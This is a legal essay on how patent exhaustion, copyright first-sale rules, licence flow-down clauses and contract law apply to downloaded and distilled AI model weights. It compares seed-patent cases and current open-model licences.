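Monsanto and Lexmark had both imposed single-use terms, but only Monsanto won. *A Framework for Patent Exhaustion of Self-Replicating Technologies* (Freeman Rosenzweig, 2020) explains that Monsanto won because Bowman grew beans that the company had never sold, whereas Impression resold cartridges that Lexmark itself had put on the market.

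The Federal Circuit's decision in *LifeScan Scotland, Ltd. v. Shasta Technologies, LLC* (2013) largely rules out the objection that a releaser sells nothing because its downloads are free. LifeScan made blood-glucose meters. It gave away 60 per cent of them through healthcare providers, sold the rest below cost and earned its profit on disposable test strips. When Shasta began selling strips that fitted the meters, LifeScan sued under a patent on a method of detecting errors by comparing two readings from the same strip.

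The Federal Circuit found that the meter performed everything inventive in the method, because it did the comparing. A patient who received a meter therefore had the right to use it as intended, with anyone's strips, so Shasta wasn't helping anyone to infringe. The district court had made an exception for the free meters because LifeScan earned nothing from giving them away. The Federal Circuit disagreed and held that a gift also exhausts a patent if it is an "authorized and unconditional transfer of title". National Law Review's *Exhausting Patent Rights Without Sale* notes that the court had not addressed this question before and that the panel was divided.

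A company that gives away a model and earns its money from hosting is in a similar position to LifeScan. If it held a patent on a method of running the model, and the released files did everything inventive in that method, the company probably couldn't use the patent to push users onto its own servers.

Whether a download transfers title is less clear, because no object changes hands. The server sends a signal, and the downloader's computer makes a copy on a disk the downloader already owns. In *Bloomer v. McQuewan* (1853), a precedent cited in *LifeScan*, the defendants had built their patented planing machines themselves, with permission, and the Supreme Court still treated the machines as private property outside the patent's control. A downloaded copy seems similar. If people must accept a licence before downloading, however, the releaser can argue that the transfer wasn't "unconditional".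 *Lexmark* makes such conditions irrelevant to patent rights after a sale, but it didn't involve a gift.

### Harvests and saved seed in the EU

The European Union's biotechnology directive extends a patent to later generations of a plant. Article 10 limits that extension for material put on the market in a member state by the patent owner or with the owner's consent. The patent doesn't cover what grows from this material if the growth "necessarily results" from the use for which it was marketed. The exemption ends if somebody uses the new material for further propagation.

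Under Article 10, the patent owner can't object to reproduction that the product's intended use requires. A farmer who buys seed to grow soybeans therefore gets a harvest that anyone can eat or process, but the patent applies again if someone plants it. Bowman would have lost under this rule too, but Article 10 covers incidental reproduction, which the US court left open.

A similar rule for models would exempt the copies that a computer makes while running Alder. It might exempt more if the laboratory had released Alder for people to customise. Fay could then argue that her fine-tune necessarily results from the intended use, though she would lose the exemption once somebody made further copies from it.

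Article 11 adds an exception for farm-saved seed. When the patent owner sells seed to a farmer for agricultural use, the sale implies permission to replant the harvest on the farmer's own farm. The conditions are set by Article 14 of Regulation 2100/94, the EU's law on plant varieties, which limits the exception to listed crops, including wheat, barley, potatoes and oilseed rape. Small farmers pay nothing, and others pay the right holder less than the normal licence fee. Soybeans are not on the list, so a European farmer in Bowman's position could not have relied on this exception, even for seed from his own licensed crop. Article 11 also lets farmers use patented breeding animals for agriculture, but not sell them as part of a commercial breeding business.

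The equivalent for models would let a company fine-tune Alder for its own staff, perhaps for a fee, but not publish the result. That might be a reasonable way to protect revenue, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster from fine-tuning a model and using it privately.

### Tests for products that reproduce

Several scholars have tried to define "making" for products that reproduce as people use them. Lim borrows a test from *Schütz v. Werit* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether replacing the plastic bottle inside a patented metal cage amounted to making a new container. A court would look at three things:

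1. The ordinary meaning of "making" in the circumstances, including what buyers and sellers in that market expect.
2. Whether the act reproduces the inventive core of the product, and how far stopping it would restrict competition.
3. How long the patented part lasts compared with the rest.

By this test, Bowman made new soybeans. The elevator sold its beans for food and feed, so planting them went against market expectations, and each new bean contained the gene Monsanto had invented. Comparing lifespans is less useful for a soybean, because the trait lasts exactly as long as the bean.

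Kevin Rodkey, a patent attorney whose argument Lim discusses, takes the opposite view, that the sale should also exhaust the patent holder's exclusive right to make more seed. He argues that resistance to weedkiller has no value in food or feed, so nobody buys Roundup Ready seed except to grow it. The first seed already contains everything inventive, and ordinary farming produces the later seeds.

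Lim compares this to buying a Russian doll with all the smaller dolls inside. But the buyer and seller of a doll know how many it contains and can set the price accordingly, whereas a soybean can have any number of descendants. If Monsanto lost control after the first sale, it would have to charge for every future generation up front, and few farmers could pay. This argument is good for a company that depends on seed sales, but weaker for a developer that chose to release its model for free.

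Freeman Rosenzweig thinks that existing rules can settle the questions *Bowman* left open. The first question is whether someone's act drew on the patented knowledge. A landowner who ignores some windblown plants and can't identify the crop has probably not infringed. If someone did infringe, exhaustion excuses only what they did with items included in an authorised sale. Any later copy needs permission, even if it arises during research or breeding.

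Lim disagrees here with two other scholars. She later read *Bowman* as accepting incidental copying for a lawful purpose, but notes that the court expressly left the question open. Adanna Uwazurike would count reproduction as "making" only when the person knew that it infringed. Freeman Rosenzweig replies that stricter liability gives users a reason to stop a self-reproducing product from spreading.

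Rogers (2013), in *The Inexhaustible Right to Exclude Reproduction Doctrine*, broadly supports the *Bowman* rule but objects that its restrictions "run with the seeds" and may bind later users who don't know about them. He also distinguishes things that can direct their own reproduction, such as viruses, from those that need outside machinery, such as a DNA molecule. Model weights also need outside machinery, so a downloader who blamed the model for copying itself would have an even weaker case than Bowman had.

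Lim's test and Freeman Rosenzweig's seem to give different results for open-weight models. Almost everyone expects people to run, shrink and fine-tune open weights, so Lim's test, which relies on market expectations, favours the downloader. Under Freeman Rosenzweig's test, new copies need permission however ordinary they are. The choice of test matters most when a model has no explicit licence. Freeman Rosenzweig's is closer to *Bowman*, but a court could often reach Lim's result by finding an implied licence.

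### Copyright and the copies that software needs

Copyright's version of exhaustion is the **first-sale rule**. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a notice that a publisher had printed in a novel, forbidding shops to sell it for less than a dollar. Section 109 of the Copyright Act now lets the owner of a lawfully made copy sell it or give it away. According to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017), the court in *Lexmark* aligned patent law with an earlier decision that had applied the first-sale rule internationally. The rule covers only the particular copy. As Lim notes, the buyer of a book can pass it on or destroy it but can't copy it.

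Software needs an extra rule because people can't run a program without copying it. Under Section 117 of the Copyright Act, someone who owns a copy of a program may copy or adapt it as "an essential step in the utilization of the computer program". A federal appeals court read this broadly in *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), letting Titleserv fix bugs in programs it had paid a consultant to write, adapt them to a new system and add features. The owner still needs the copyright holder's permission to pass an adapted version to others. Section 117 might not apply to weights at all, because the Act defines a program as a set of statements or instructions, and a weights file contains numbers that other software reads.

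Both sections protect owners of copies, so software companies insist that their customers merely hold licences. Timothy Vernor bought used copies of the design program AutoCAD from an architecture firm and tried to sell them on eBay. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the firm had never owned its copies and so couldn't sell them to him. Under the court's test, the firm was only a licensee because Autodesk had called the transaction a licence, significantly restricted transfers and imposed notable limits on use.

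The same court reached the opposite result in *UMG v. Augusto* (2011), which concerned promotional CDs that a record company had mailed to music critics and radio programmers. The company labeled the CDs as licensed copies and forbade resale, but the recipients hadn't asked for them and the company made no effort to get them back. The court held that the recipients owned the CDs.

Open-weight releases fall between AutoCAD and the CDs. The releaser never expects the file back, and a permissive licence restricts very little, so the downloader looks like an owner. A licence that bans certain uses and limits transfers looks more like Autodesk's. Under *Vernor*, a copyright owner may keep more control by adding such restrictions, whereas *Lexmark* prevents a patent owner that sells a product from keeping patent control that way.

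Even an owner has trouble passing on a digital file, because sending it creates a new copy. ReDigi ran a marketplace for second-hand songs and deleted the seller's file as it transferred the song to the buyer. As Freeman Rosenzweig reports, an appeals court held in 2018 that the transfer still infringed the right to reproduce the music.

The EU Court of Justice was more flexible in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), deciding that customers who downloaded Oracle's software and paid once for unlimited use had bought their copies. Customers could resell those copies if they made their own unusable, and the new owner could download the program from Oracle's website. The court relied on customers having paid a fee that reflected the copy's value, so the ruling doesn't fit free downloads well. In *Tom Kabinet* (2019), the court declined to extend the ruling to e-books. Courts might follow *Tom Kabinet*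 if they classified weights as data instead of software.

### Five things people do with downloaded weights

This example assumes that the laboratory has a patent on Alder's architecture and a copyright in its weights, and that it published the file without any terms. It could instead have used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and distribute the material and covers any patents that the material itself would infringe. The licence's main conditions apply only to people who distribute copies, who must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed.

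Running Alder is the clearest example of use. The copies in memory are incidental to getting answers, and a laboratory that published weights for anyone to download could hardly deny an implied licence to run them. A company that installs Alder on a thousand servers has a weaker argument, because it has made a thousand lasting copies. Apache 2.0 removes the doubt by permitting both use and copying. If the company only sells access, it doesn't have to credit the laboratory, because its customers never receive a copy of the model.

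Quinn's quantised copy is a new file, but he made it for the ordinary purpose of running Alder. If the original won't fit on his laptop, shrinking it resembles the "essential step" in section 117, and *Krause* supports his position. Some software rounds the weights while loading them and never saves a second file. His case is much weaker if he uploads the copy, because section 117 doesn't let him distribute an adaptation and exhaustion doesn't cover new copies. Under Apache 2.0 he can upload it if he meets the licence's conditions on notices and changes.

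Fine-tuning can be seen as either using a model or making a new one. Fay might argue that she only altered a machine she owns. In *Wilbur-Ellis v. Kuther* (1964), the Supreme Court let the buyer of second-hand fish-canning machines modify them to pack smaller cans, because it considered the changes close to repair. If Fay overwrote her only copy of Alder, she would still have only one model. But people usually keep the original and save several versions during training, which is closer to making. Copyright law is stricter because adapting a work is itself one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights. Section 117 would help Fay only while she kept the model to herself.

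Fay has a better defence under patent law for the adapter because, like Shasta's test strips, it works only with something the user already has. If the download exhausted the patent rights in that copy, users who add the adapter don't infringe, so Fay isn't helping them to infringe. Apache 2.0 permits both the adapter and the full fine-tune, but its patent licence wouldn't cover a training method that the laboratory had patented and not released with Alder. Fay would need separate permission to use that method.

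Republishing Alder unchanged counts as making, because the uploader keeps a copy, the host stores another and every downloader gets one more. Selling a laptop with Alder on its drive is different, because an owner can pass on that particular copy. Even under *UsedSoft*, the uploader would have to give up the original and could pass it to only one new owner. So a laboratory that posts weights on its website doesn't automatically let others post them elsewhere. Apache 2.0 does allow this, and the laboratory can't withdraw that permission from people who keep to the licence's terms.

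Mara's merge is also making, because she starts with two files and ends with three, and she creates the third to get a new model, not to run either of the old ones. The closest equivalent in farming is breeding from a patented plant. Freeman Rosenzweig thinks the reasoning in *Bowman* weighs strongly against exhaustion in that case, because the Plant Variety Protection Act has an exception for breeding and the Patent Act doesn't. Apache 2.0 would give Mara permission to use Alder, but whoever fine-tuned the mathematics model may have added stricter terms for their changes, so she has to check both licences.

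## Writing licence terms that pass to derivatives

Apache 2.0 gives away nearly everything, so a releaser that wants to keep more has to write its own terms. Those terms are hard to apply to people the releaser never deals with. For example, Fay may accept Alder's licence and then hand her fine-tune to someone who has never seen it. The usual remedy is a **flow-down clause**, which obliges each recipient to impose the same terms on the next. Seed companies and biologists wrote contracts for self-copying material long before AI developers did, and not all of them relied on flow-down.

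### Contracts for seeds and cells

Monsanto's solution was to have American growers sign an agreement that banned both replanting seed and giving it to anyone else who would plant it (Monsanto, 2011). Everyone who wanted to plant the seed therefore had to deal with the company. Even the dealer who sold the seed could not grant the licence, which took effect only when Monsanto's headquarters issued the grower a number. A farmer could still sell a field with the crop already growing in it, so the agreement required the seller to warn the buyer in writing that the buyer needed an agreement too.

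Much of the rest of Monsanto's licence concerned evidence and penalties. On seven days' written notice, the company could inspect fields and storage bins, take samples and demand invoices and aerial photographs. Any violation ended the licence automatically, but the grower's duties continued for seed already bought. A grower who lost in court owed Monsanto's legal fees and the cost of its investigation. Monsanto posted new terms every year, and growers accepted them by continuing to use the seed. One-season terms are still in use. The seed company KWS licenses its hybrid rye for "a single planting" (KWS, 2025).

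The US National Institutes of Health's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995), a standard contract for laboratories that share cells and viruses, sorts whatever the recipient produces into categories and assigns an owner to each. A one-season rule wouldn't suit these laboratories, because the recipient has to grow the material to study it.

| Category | Meaning | Owner | Can the recipient pass it on? |
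|---|---|---|---|
| Progeny | Unmodified descendants, such as "cell from cell" | Provider | No, the provider handles requests |
| Unmodified derivatives | A working part or product of the original, such as a protein that its DNA expresses | Provider | No, the provider handles requests |
| Modifications | Things the recipient makes that contain the material | Recipient, except for the material inside | To non-profit bodies for research and teaching, on equally protective terms; commercial transfers need the provider's consent |
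| Other substances | Things the recipient makes by using the material that contain none of it | Recipient | Yes, freely |

Most of this transfers well to models. Quinn's quantised copy is close to progeny. Fay's full fine-tune and Mara's merge are modifications, so each maker would own what she added, and the laboratory would keep its share and a veto over commercial use. Fay's adapter and Dev's student contain none of Alder, so their makers could do as they liked. NIH deliberately gave providers no "reach-through" rights, meaning ownership of products developed with the material that don't contain it. The category of unmodified derivatives transfers badly. If an expressed protein belongs to the provider, then by analogy Alder's laboratory would own every answer Alder produces.

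NIH also warned that the agreement may not bind an organisation that hasn't signed it. NIH's solution was a public list of signatories, which each sign once and then exchange material by short letter. This is practical for universities with legal offices, but not for millions of anonymous downloaders.

The Open Source Seed Initiative, which American plant breeders and farmers founded in 2012, wanted to let people do anything with its seed except restrict what others did with it, the opposite of Monsanto's terms. Kloppenburg (2014) recounts in *The unexpected outcome of the Open Source Seed Initiative's licensing debate* that the group spent nearly two years on a binding licence. It found that it could write an enforceable one, but the text was so complex that people were unlikely to pass it on with the seed. Many organisations, mostly in the global south, also rejected legal restrictions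 on principle. In February 2014 the group replaced the licence with a pledge short enough to print on a seed packet. Anyone who opens the packet promises not to restrict the seeds or their derivatives and to include the pledge with any transfer.

In 2014 Kloppenburg thought the seed pledge was "likely not legally binding". By 2020, in *The Open Source Seed Initiative*, Kloppenburg was claiming "both moral and legal force" for it, without citing a ruling. Lane (2023), in *Cracking the Code*, considers the pledge unenforceable as it stands, but thinks a contract version might bind those who agreed to it. Even so, by 2020 breeders had pledged more than 450 varieties, and 71 seed companies were selling them. A similar pledge for AI models could encourage developers to credit the model they built on, but it would be much less useful against someone who intends harm.

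### Which licences releasers choose

Most people and companies that release popular models have chosen short permissive licences over contracts like Monsanto's. The table below breaks down the licences of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026. The figure for other explicit licences is what remains after subtracting the groups they name.

| Licence | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
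| Apache 2.0 | 223 | 44.6% |
| MIT | 63 | 12.6% |
| Other permissive licences | 21 | 4.2% |
| Custom licences with use restrictions (Llama, RAIL, DeepSeek and others) | 89 | 17.8% |
| Gemma terms | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other explicit licences, such as modified MIT | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

The permissive group includes 96 Qwen models. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the licences nor the models' description pages mention it.

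Google has since moved towards the permissive group. When it launched its Gemma models, it justified custom terms in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) by arguing that a lack of restrictions can raise risks when a malicious actor has the technology. In April, Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that the newest version would use Apache 2.0. Earlier versions remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026).

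### The licences clause by clause

The table compares those older Gemma terms with Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for its Kimi K2 model, and Apache 2.0. It also includes OpenRAIL-M, the best-known of the "responsible AI licences" (RAIL), which the BigScience research project and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted in 2022. Kimi K2's licence is the plain MIT licence with an added clause on large products.

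| Clause | Llama 4 | Older Gemma terms | OpenRAIL-M | Kimi K2 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "derivative" | Not defined | Modified and distilled models | Modified and distilled models | Not defined | Modified versions that count as original works |
| Flow-down | Pass on the licence | Pass on the licence and write the use restrictions into any new terms | Same as Gemma | Keep the notice | Pass on the licence |
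| Use restrictions | Separate policy | Separate policy | List attached to the licence | None | None |
| Credit | "Built with Llama", and "Llama" at the start of a new model's name | Notice file | Keep existing notices | Large products must display "Kimi K2" | Keep existing notices |
| Size threshold | 700 million monthly users | None | None | 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | None |
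| Termination | Meta may end it after a breach | Google may end it after a breach | No general clause | None | Patent licence ends if the user sues over patents |
| Remote changes | None stated | Google may revise the use policy and restrict use remotely | Licensor may restrict use or update the model remotely | None | None |

**Definition of a derivative.** Google's older terms cover any model created by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output" of Gemma so that it performs similarly. The wording closely follows OpenRAIL-M, and Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* repeats it for medical models. Google's definition covers a student like Dev's even if the student contains none of Gemma's weights, although a student that learned only chemistry homework might not "perform similarly". Google claims no rights in Gemma's answers themselves. The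 Llama 4 and Kimi K2 licences use "derivative works", a copyright term whose scope is uncertain if weights have no copyright. The K2 licence mentions only "software and associated documentation files", not weights. Moonshot AI's later *Kimi K3 License* (2026) lists weights and parameters.

Llama's flow-down clause only requires a developer who distributes a fine-tune to attach a copy of the licence. Gemma's also requires the developer to make the use restrictions "an enforceable provision" of their own terms, which gives them a contract claim against users who break the restrictions. Neither clause requires the developer to check what users do. Gemma's definition of distribution includes access over the internet, so a company that hosts a model without releasing its weights still has to pass on the restrictions.

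**Naming and credit.** The Llama 4 naming rule applies to any published model trained or improved with Llama 4 or its outputs. It replaced a ban in earlier Llama licences on using outputs to improve other language models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) reproduces the old ban in a comparison of the two licences. A naming rule is easy to obey and check, but it works for only one releaser at a time. If two parents of a merged model both had such a rule, the model's name could not start with both required names.

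**Size thresholds.** Meta applies its threshold of 700 million users only once, to the month before Llama 4's release, so a company that passes it later needs no special licence. Kimi K2's test applies at any time, but it only requires a large product to show the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the K3 licence is stricter. A company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take more than $20 million in any twelve months. K2's revenue test used the same sum but counted one product's revenue in a month. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* suggests the purpose. Few customers can run a model as large as K3 themselves, so most will rent it from a cloud company, and cloud companies are few and easy to find. Of all the clauses here,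 this one is closest to Monsanto's approach of making every commercial grower deal with the company.

**Termination.** After a breach, Meta can require the user to delete the "Llama Materials", which means Meta's model and any portion of it. Fay could argue that her shifted weights are not a portion. Google's older terms are harder to dispute because they also require the user to delete all derivatives, and Dev's student model would count as one.

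In the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google reserves the right to update the list of forbidden uses but, unlike Monsanto, doesn't promise to send anyone the new version. The first Gemma terms also required "reasonable efforts to use the latest version", as OpenRAIL-M does. Willison disliked this because people often run their own copy to avoid updates that break their prompts, and the current Gemma terms no longer include it. Google's right to restrict use "remotely" has little effect on a file on Quinn's laptop, which has no connection to Google. Monsanto got its evidence through an inspection clause, which neither Meta nor Google has in its terms.

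### Whether a download makes a contract

By its terms, Meta's licence binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or who uses or distributes any part of Llama 4. A click is good evidence of agreement, but use alone is much weaker. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court held that people who clicked a button to download a free program hadn't agreed to terms they would have had to scroll down the page to see. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), another appeals court held that a link to the terms near the checkout button wasn't enough either. Someone who downloads Alder by typing a command may never open a web page.

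A company that knows the terms has a weaker argument that it isn't bound by them. Verio, a web-hosting firm, queried a database of internet domain names every day and saw the owner's terms with each answer. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the court held Verio to those terms because it kept coming back for more data. A person who downloads Alder once and keeps the file differs from Verio because they don't keep coming back.

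A copyright claim doesn't depend on whether the user agreed to the licence, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission. It does matter whether a licence term is a *condition* of that permission or only a *promise* by the user. Robert Jacobsen managed a free program for controlling model trains, and its licence let people distribute changed versions "provided that" they described their changes. A competitor copied some of its files without the authors' names or the required notices. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit treated the terms as conditions. The competitor had therefore infringed copyright and not just broken a contract, so Jacobsen could seek an injunction for infringement.

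Wording can affect whether a licence term reads as a condition or a promise. Google's older terms let people distribute Gemma "if you meet all of the following conditions", which fits *Jacobsen* well. Meta grants its rights first and then tells distributors what they "shall" do, which sounds more like a promise. Moonshot put its Kimi K2 credit rule at the end, after the disclaimer and outside the part that lists conditions.

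Careful wording can't make every licence term enforceable through copyright, though. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), World of Warcraft players had broken the game's rules by using a program that played for them. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act itself involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting. A rule that distributors must credit Alder passes this test, but a ban on using Alder to harass people probably doesn't.

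### When copyright law blocks the contract

Nobody knows whether copyright protects model weights, so a releaser may have only its contract to rely on. Even a clear agreement can fail because of **preemption**, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal appeals courts disagree about when preemption defeats them.

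In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on CD-ROM. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer version, whose licence forbade commercial use, and sold access to the data online. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, assumed that the listings had no copyright but still enforced the licence. It reasoned that contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright, because copyright restricts everyone, whereas a contract restricts only the people who made it.

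*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) reached the opposite result. Genius publishes song lyrics that it mostly doesn't own, under terms that forbid commercial copying. To catch copiers, it alternated straight and curly apostrophes in some lyrics so that they spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. The Second Circuit, in New York, still rejected the contract claim, holding that a promise not to copy the lyrics was in substance the right that copyright gives an owner. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

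Henderson and Lemley argue that weak copyright therefore leaves a releaser without an infringement claim, and that preemption may also defeat the contract that was supposed to replace it. The risk of preemption varies by clause. A ban on copying or fine-tuning looks most like copyright, while a ban on harassment or a duty to display a name looks much less like it. A promise to pay is safer still, since the Second Circuit itself allowed a claim for breach of one in *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal* (2012), so Moonshot's demand for a paid agreement may be easier to defend than a general ban on fine-tuning.

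Meta and Google both chose California's courts, which can't be relied on to follow *ProCD*. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge there refused to let the social network X use its terms to stop a company from copying public posts. The judge thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system over material its users had written.

### Remedies, and courts outside the United States

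A releaser that wins a contract case may not recover much money. Contract damages usually compensate for a loss, and a laboratory that gives Alder away loses little money when someone misuses it. Moonshot could at least point to an unpaid fee. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, but only if the owner registered the work in time, and the Copyright Office would first have to accept that a human wrote the weights. The Llama 4 and Gemma terms also lack Monsanto's clause on legal fees, so Meta or Google would normally pay its own lawyers even if it won. A court order to stop the misuse is probably more useful to a releaser than damages, but a court can only issue one against a person it can find.

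European law leaves more room for contracts over unprotected material. PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison site, took flight data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept terms that forbade this. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU Court of Justice assumed that neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. It held that EU database law therefore didn't limit what Ryanair could demand by contract, which is nearly the opposite of the ruling in *ML Genius*. The court left the contract's validity to national law.

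European courts have also enforced open-source software licences. In 2004 a Munich court enforced the GPL, which requires people to share modified versions on the same terms, against Sitecom. The company had distributed networking software without the licence text and source code that the GPL requires. In 2024 a Paris appeals court awarded the software company Entr'Ouvert €650,000 against the telecoms group Orange for breaking the same licence. Copyright clearly covered those programs, but it may not cover model weights. German law also excludes surprising clauses from standard terms and voids unfair ones, so a court there might not enforce a duty to delete every student model if it were buried in a download licence.

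A licence can also exclude people and companies by location. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people who live in the European Union and companies based there.

### Arguments over use restrictions

The main argument for use restrictions is that releasers have few alternatives. Henderson and Lemley accept that nobody can reliably stop people from modifying open weights for harmful purposes, which leaves terms of use as a releaser's main hope for private enforcement. Even terms that never reach a court can give a company's lawyers a reason to turn down a project and a host a reason to remove a model. Chae and colleagues add that making people acknowledge the rules before they download creates some friction. They propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models, with a use policy attached and a grant that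 covers other rights as well as copyright. They argue that standard Apache 2.0 permits use so broadly that a separate policy cannot legally withdraw any of that permission.

The restrictions are often vague. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which could cover writing a harsh film review. Restrictions also differ between licences. In Chae and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek's cover military use, Stable Diffusion's cover medical and legal uses, and Gemma's cover sexually explicit material. If Mara merged descendants of two such models, she would have to obey both sets of restrictions and pass both on.

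Vague terms can also discourage research. Meta's policy forbids users to let Llama 4 interact with outside tools "designed to generate unlawful content". A researcher who tests whether an attack program can defeat Llama 4's safeguards might break that rule. Monsanto's seed agreement also restricted research, allowing growers only to compare their crops' performance and yields for their own use. In 2009, a group of 26 maize-insect scientists told the US Environmental Protection Agency that such contracts prevented independent research on important questions.

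Henderson and Lemley conclude that good uses should be separated from bad by statute, not by private companies. Chae and colleagues reply that written rules help researchers by showing them what is allowed. Clear rules do, but many of the current ones are unclear. A short list of specific acts that most people already condemn, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent, would avoid most of these objections.

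### When the second recipient drops the terms

Suppose Alder can generate images, and its licence requires credit, forbids sexual images of real people and has a flow-down clause like Gemma's. Fay clicks "I accept", fine-tunes Alder and publishes the result with all the terms attached. Mara downloads Fay's model, merges it with another, deletes the licence and posts the merge as "free for any use". Quinn, who has never heard of Alder, downloads the merge, shrinks it and sells a service that undresses people in photographs.

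Fay has done what she promised. The laboratory has a contract claim against Mara if she saw the terms, and her deleting them suggests she did. But it can't use that claim to stop Quinn, and it would struggle to put a price on its loss.

The laboratory has no contract claim against Quinn, because he agreed to nothing. It could send him the licence and argue that he accepts it by continuing to use the model. But unlike Verio, he takes nothing new from the laboratory, so a court would probably reject that argument. To claim that he interfered with Mara's contract, the laboratory would have to prove that he knew about it.

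Copyright in Alder, if any exists, would give the laboratory a much better case. Mara could not give Quinn permission she didn't have, so his copies would infringe. His ignorance might reduce the damages but would not be a defence. *MDY* wouldn't help him either, because he has no licence and copyright covers both copying and shrinking the model. A patent on Alder's architecture would have a similar effect if the law treated Mara's distribution as unauthorised. Monsanto relied on a patent in its case against Bowman over his elevator beans.

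Without a copyright or a patent, the laboratory is unlikely to succeed in a claim against Quinn. The people in the photographs may have their own claim under privacy law or a statute on fake sexual images, which would not depend on Alder's licence.

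## Controlling distillation

Quinn, Fay and Mara all work from Alder's weights file, but Dev trains a student model on the answers Alder's model gives. If the student contains none of Alder's weights, a right in those weights doesn't cover it, and anyone who downloads it from Dev won't receive Alder's licence with it.

What the teacher's owner can do about this depends on where the teacher runs. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on their own servers and sell answers through an interface. Every question comes from an account with a payment method and a network address, so staff can look for suspicious patterns and slow the account down or close it. Dev runs Alder on his own computer. The laboratory never sees his questions and has no account to close, so it has to rely on the law, and only if it finds out about the student at all. (How to detect a distilled student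 is a problem of tracing.)

### Copyright in a model's answers

Dev copies Alder's answers word for word into a training file, and copyright normally restricts that kind of copying. But copyright requires a human author, and this rule is an even bigger obstacle to protecting answers than to protecting weights, because nobody at the laboratory chose the words of the answers or read the questions. Henderson and Lemley see little basis for an AI company to claim any rights in what its model produces. They add that several companies disclaim ownership of the output, or assign it to the customer, while forbidding the customer to use the output to compete with them.

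Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, also objects that distillation copies the teacher model's behaviour, and copyright does not protect function. He cites *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), in which a US appeals court let Borland copy the menu commands of a rival's spreadsheet because the menu was a method of operating the program.

In the closest case to distillation that a US appeals court has decided, the teachers were human. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database. Its editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment, and link each one to the passage it comes from. A start-up called Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judgments. It hired another company, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages graded from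 "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross's program therefore learned from the editors' choices of passage, much as Dev's student learns from Alder's answers.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. She rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, because Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes that the trial judge had compared one by one with the memos and the judgments.

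That reasoning about competition would help a laboratory whose rival trains a replacement for its model, but the laboratory would probably never get to use it. Fair use matters only if there is a copyright to infringe. Alder's answers probably have no copyright because no person writes them, whereas Thomson Reuters's editors wrote its headnotes.

The court also limited its decision. It called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI was not generative, since it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. The trial judge had made the same reservation in 2025, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit pointed out at the time. The appeal concerned only whether the headnotes were original and whether the use was fair. For the appeal, Ross didn't dispute that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for the copying.

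Lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance disagrees in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect an idea's wording if there are very few ways to express it. Either way, the ruling could hurt AI companies sued by authors more than it could help them sue distillers.

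### Contracts, secrets and computer access

A customer who accepted a ban on training competing models is easier to sue for breach of contract than for infringement. Copyright law may still preempt the contract claim, because a promise not to copy answers for training closely resembles a copyright in the answers. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing are even harder to enforce than bans on harmful use, since antitrust law and the rules against misuse of intellectual property can also defeat them. The terms bind only those who accepted them, so if a customer posts a million answers online, a stranger can train on them without breaching the contract.

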